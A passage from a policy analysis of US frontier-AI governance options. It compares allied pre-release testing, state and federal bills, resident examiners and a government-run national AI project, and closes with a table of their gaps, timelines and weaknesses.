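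AI companies have made their own proposals. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a stronger CAISI and national rules that would be modelled on state laws and then replace them. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

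States could act sooner than Congress. In November a report commissioned by California's governor called for independent monitors in laboratories and state power to order emergency shutdowns. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January. California has legal authority over most of the leading companies because they are based there. But it has no signals-intelligence agency and cannot grant clearances, so its monitors would struggle to judge a secret attack on encryption.

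Companies already wait for approval in practice, without knowing the criteria or having a right of appeal. That is the best reply to supporters of a fast-moving industry, who will object that any approval system slows American companies while Chinese ones carry on. A law with firm deadlines could make releases faster and more predictable than they were in June, especially if companies could release a model whenever the government missed its deadline.

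### Standing access for allied testers

The quickest reform for allies would be a written agreement that lets trusted foreign institutes test American models before release. Britain is the obvious first partner because its AI Security Institute already tests many models with the companies' consent. OpenAI's federal framework lists that cooperation among the foundations for future rules. Under a standing agreement, the British would receive a model at the same time as American testers, and both sides would promise to share serious findings.

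The US and British governments signed a memorandum on testing AI together in April 2024, and their institutes later published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The governments could add a firm right of access without legislation, though the Commerce Department should confirm in writing that such testing needs no export licence. The State Department took a similar step for weapons technology in 2024, when it let approved British and Australian organisations receive many controlled items without individual licences.

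An agreement would prevent a repeat of September, when a single White House request interrupted British testing. It would also give the US government a second opinion from a team that took only four days in November to find that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network.

American officials may reply that every additional tester is another possible leak, and there is a precedent. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, came to Los Alamos as part of a British team, and the Americans had relied on British assurances about him. But an AI tester does not need to hold the weights. The developer can keep the model on its own computers, record everything the testers do and cut off their access. Letting a close ally test a model is therefore much less risky than sharing a bomb design, except where the tests themselves produce a dangerous secret, such as a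 new attack on a cipher. For those tests, the two governments could use the arrangements their intelligence agencies already have.

### A national project

The most drastic option is to bring frontier AI research under government control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site, and the companies to work with the government much as aircraft makers work with the Pentagon. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

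Aschenbrenner's main reason was security. He thought no private company could protect its work from a determined foreign intelligence service without extensive government help. Harris and Harris went further in their 2025 report for Gladstone AI, asking what a project would need to withstand spies and sabotage. They also worried about who would control the result.

A project of this kind would solve the legal difficulty with clearances. The government would pay for the research and own or control the results, so officials could classify them. Every cleared researcher would have the same employer or a contract with the same agency, and officials would see progress as it happened.

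Governments could sign contracts with willing companies, but taking over unwilling ones would be expensive. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes. Anthropic alone was valued at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November, Hashim and colleagues reported. New data centres that could resist a leading intelligence service would take years to build, and many foreign researchers would not get access.

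Opponents also fear what other countries would do. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American attempt to monopolise the most powerful AI could provoke China into sabotaging it. Supporters can answer that a race between private companies already invites theft and sabotage, and that the companies have weaker defences. Another danger is that a single secret project would give a president control over the most capable models, with few outsiders able to object. Congressional oversight and independent inspectors would reduce that danger, but most members of Congress would not be allowed to see the project's work.

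A smaller version is more realistic. The government could offer laboratories a secure site for their most dangerous experiments, perhaps at Los Alamos or Lawrence Livermore, and leave the rest of their research alone. This would extend the use of small cleared teams and add stronger physical security.

### Which reforms fit together?

The starting times in this table are rough estimates. They assume that work begins in December 2026 and that Congress acts quickly where it has to.

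| Option | Main gap it closes | New law? | Could start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cleared teams | Officials cannot discuss secrets with laboratories | No | Weeks to 8 months | Few people can check the work |
| Vetting without classification | Laboratories cannot search government files | Yes, to make it compulsory | About a year | Dangerous abilities are hard to define |
| Faster entry for experts | Government lacks skilled staff | Mostly no | Weeks to months | Conflicts of interest |
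| Resident examiners | Government sees models too late | Yes, to compel access | 6 to 18 months | Examiners may lack power or independence |
| Law with criteria and court review | Companies cannot predict or appeal decisions | Yes | 6 to 18 months | Slow to pass |
| Access for allied testers | Allies depend on American goodwill | No | Weeks | More people who could leak |
| National project | Private security is too weak | Yes, for unwilling companies | Several years | Concentrates power |

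Vetting and resident examiners support each other. An examiner can check that a company keeps unvetted staff away from its most dangerous model, and can use the list of vetted staff to decide whom to interview. Both need the same statute, which could also give a refused employee or a restricted company the right to appeal. Faster entry for experts would supply some of the examiners, as long as nobody examined a recent employer.

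Small cleared teams can start work while Congress debates the other changes. Adding examiners later would make these teams safer, because someone outside both the company and the NSA could then see how they handled a new weakness.

Other combinations conflict. A team of only cleared Americans excludes the foreign researchers whom a lighter vetting system would admit, so a government that used clearances widely would lose much of the benefit of having both systems. Allied testing would be hard to combine with a national project, because a project that classified its models by default would have to approve every British tester individually. A national project would also make most of the new statute irrelevant, because the government would have little reason to license its own models or to publish the criteria for using them.

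Congress also has a choice to make on the three main bills. If it lets companies hire private verifiers, the best evaluators may take those jobs, and the government could struggle to recruit examiners later. Starting with government examiners and adding accredited private verifiers later, as ARI proposes, avoids that competition in the early years, when the fewest people can do the work.
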